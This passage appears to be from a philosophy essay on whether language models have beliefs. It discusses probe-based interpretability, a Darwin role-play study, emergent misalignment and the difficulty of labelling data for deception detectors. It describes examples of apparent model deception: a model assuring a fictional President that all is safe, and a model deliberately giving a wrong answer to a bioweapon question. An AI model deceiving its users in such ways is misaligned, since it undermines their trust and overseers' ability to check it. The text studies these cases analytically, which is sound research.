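Chalmers and other philosophers want to explain language models in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire, a project known as propositional interpretability. Friedman and Duede observe that people often pursue it by listing what a belief does, searching a model's activations for a state that does those things, and calling that state a belief. They think this puts the parts before the behaviour they help to produce.

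Their central objection is that a state which meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards could be an acceptance, like the lawyer's attitude to her client's innocence, rather than a belief. Like a belief, what she accepts influences what she says, applies across many topics and has to fit with her other claims. Belief and acceptance differ in how they respond to stakes and evidence, and probes that sort sentences into true and false do not measure that. In Darwin's case, the model may accept the aether for the game without believing in it. A low probe score is some evidence of this, but a researcher would have to vary the game to confirm it.

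Friedman and Duede support their view with examples from biology. Nobody who studied an ostrich feather on its own would work out that feathers help birds fly. Researchers once tested electric fish with electrical signals that covered the whole body. Others watched the fish hunt and realised that such signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced much narrower ones. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier tests would have missed. By analogy, a researcher has to know what a model does in different conversations before she can tell what its internal states are for. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the model's training, standing instructions, prompt and tools, and how much of the conversation it retains.

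The role-play study partly supports them. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the model did not hold Darwin's errors very firmly just by telling it that many experts disagreed. The probe results were consistent with this finding but were not needed to reach it. The probe added more in the comparison between Open Character Training and emergent misalignment, which produced similar behaviour but different rises in probe scores. Sturgeon and colleagues take the larger rise to mean that emergent misalignment changed the model's relation to facts more deeply. An interpretationist will want to know what else that predicts. If models with higher scores keep their false claims for longer or apply them in more kinds of task, the difference belongs in the best theory of their behaviour. She has less reason to call it a difference in belief if no difference in behaviour ever follows.

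Friedman and Duede draw a more radical conclusion than she needs. They think scientists can answer many pressing questions about models without settling whether models have mental states. For an interpretationist, that question would be settled if a theory that ascribed beliefs to a model thereby predicted its behaviour across all those conversations.

### When nobody knows the goals

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered the same problem when they asked whether anyone could test a deception detector, a tool that warns when a model is deliberately trying to create a false belief. A test needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. To label them, researchers must know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

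Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's view of belief, and say that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps us infer the third. With animals, we usually know the desires. A dog near an unattended sandwich wants to eat it, so if it leaves the sandwich alone, it may believe that someone is watching. Nobody is sure what a model desires, or whether it desires anything, so the interpreter has to infer both beliefs and desires from its actions alone. Smith and colleagues call the result "very underdetermined".

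One example comes from a published test of honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but added stage directions about its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. One theory is that it believed there was a breach and wanted to deceive the President, and another is that it believed a user had asked for a scene and wanted to write a good one.

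In another example, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Google's smaller model Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A speaker trying to deceive him would be very unlikely to admit this. Smith and colleagues think the model was probably trying both to refuse and to follow the single-letter format, but they acknowledge that it may have been trying to deceive him and failed to suppress the explanation.

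Smith and colleagues suggest that more agentic models, such as those that write and run software, might make ascription easier. The best evidence that a person is lying is often an action that contradicts what she has said. A model that only converses can contradict itself, but the interpreter then has no obvious way to tell which statement expresses its belief. A coding agent that reports that a program is safe and then isolates it from the rest of the system gives the interpreter more evidence. Even so, they expect natural cases to be at least as hard to label as artificial ones, because a complicated task allows many explanations for the same step. For example, the agent may routinely isolate every program.

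### May an interpretationist look inside?

Representationalists take beliefs to be internal states, so they have reason to study activations. Interpretationists can also use activations as evidence, but what they can show with it depends on which version of interpretationism they hold.

Every interpretationist can treat activations as clues to unobserved behaviour. Suppose everything a Darwin model has said about the aether fits two theories, one that it believes in the aether and the other that it knows there is no aether but is playing along. A low probe score favours the second theory if, in earlier cases, low scores have gone with claims that models soon abandoned. The interpreter can then look for a situation in which the theories make different predictions. She might ask the model to recommend equipment for a real laboratory, and see whether it spends any of the budget on detecting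 the aether. The probe thus helps her choose between theories that fit the observed behaviour equally well.

The absence of an internal marker would be weaker evidence. Smith and colleagues think that explicitly representing a claim is perhaps sufficient for believing it, but not necessary. They imagine a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack because its searches for good moves happen to lead there. An opponent can rely on this pattern even if no part of the program represents attacks of that kind. Similarly, a belief could be a real pattern in what a model does without being a state that a probe could find.

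Suppose the two theories of the Darwin model agree about everything it would ever do. For an interpretationist who counts only behaviour, the probe is then irrelevant, and there is no fact about whether the model believes in the aether. Lewis's version also counts physical facts about the subject's insides, so a follower of Lewis could use the activations to choose between the theories. She would have to justify relying on the state that tracks modern science rather than the one that tracks Darwin's opinions, without appealing to a difference in behaviour.
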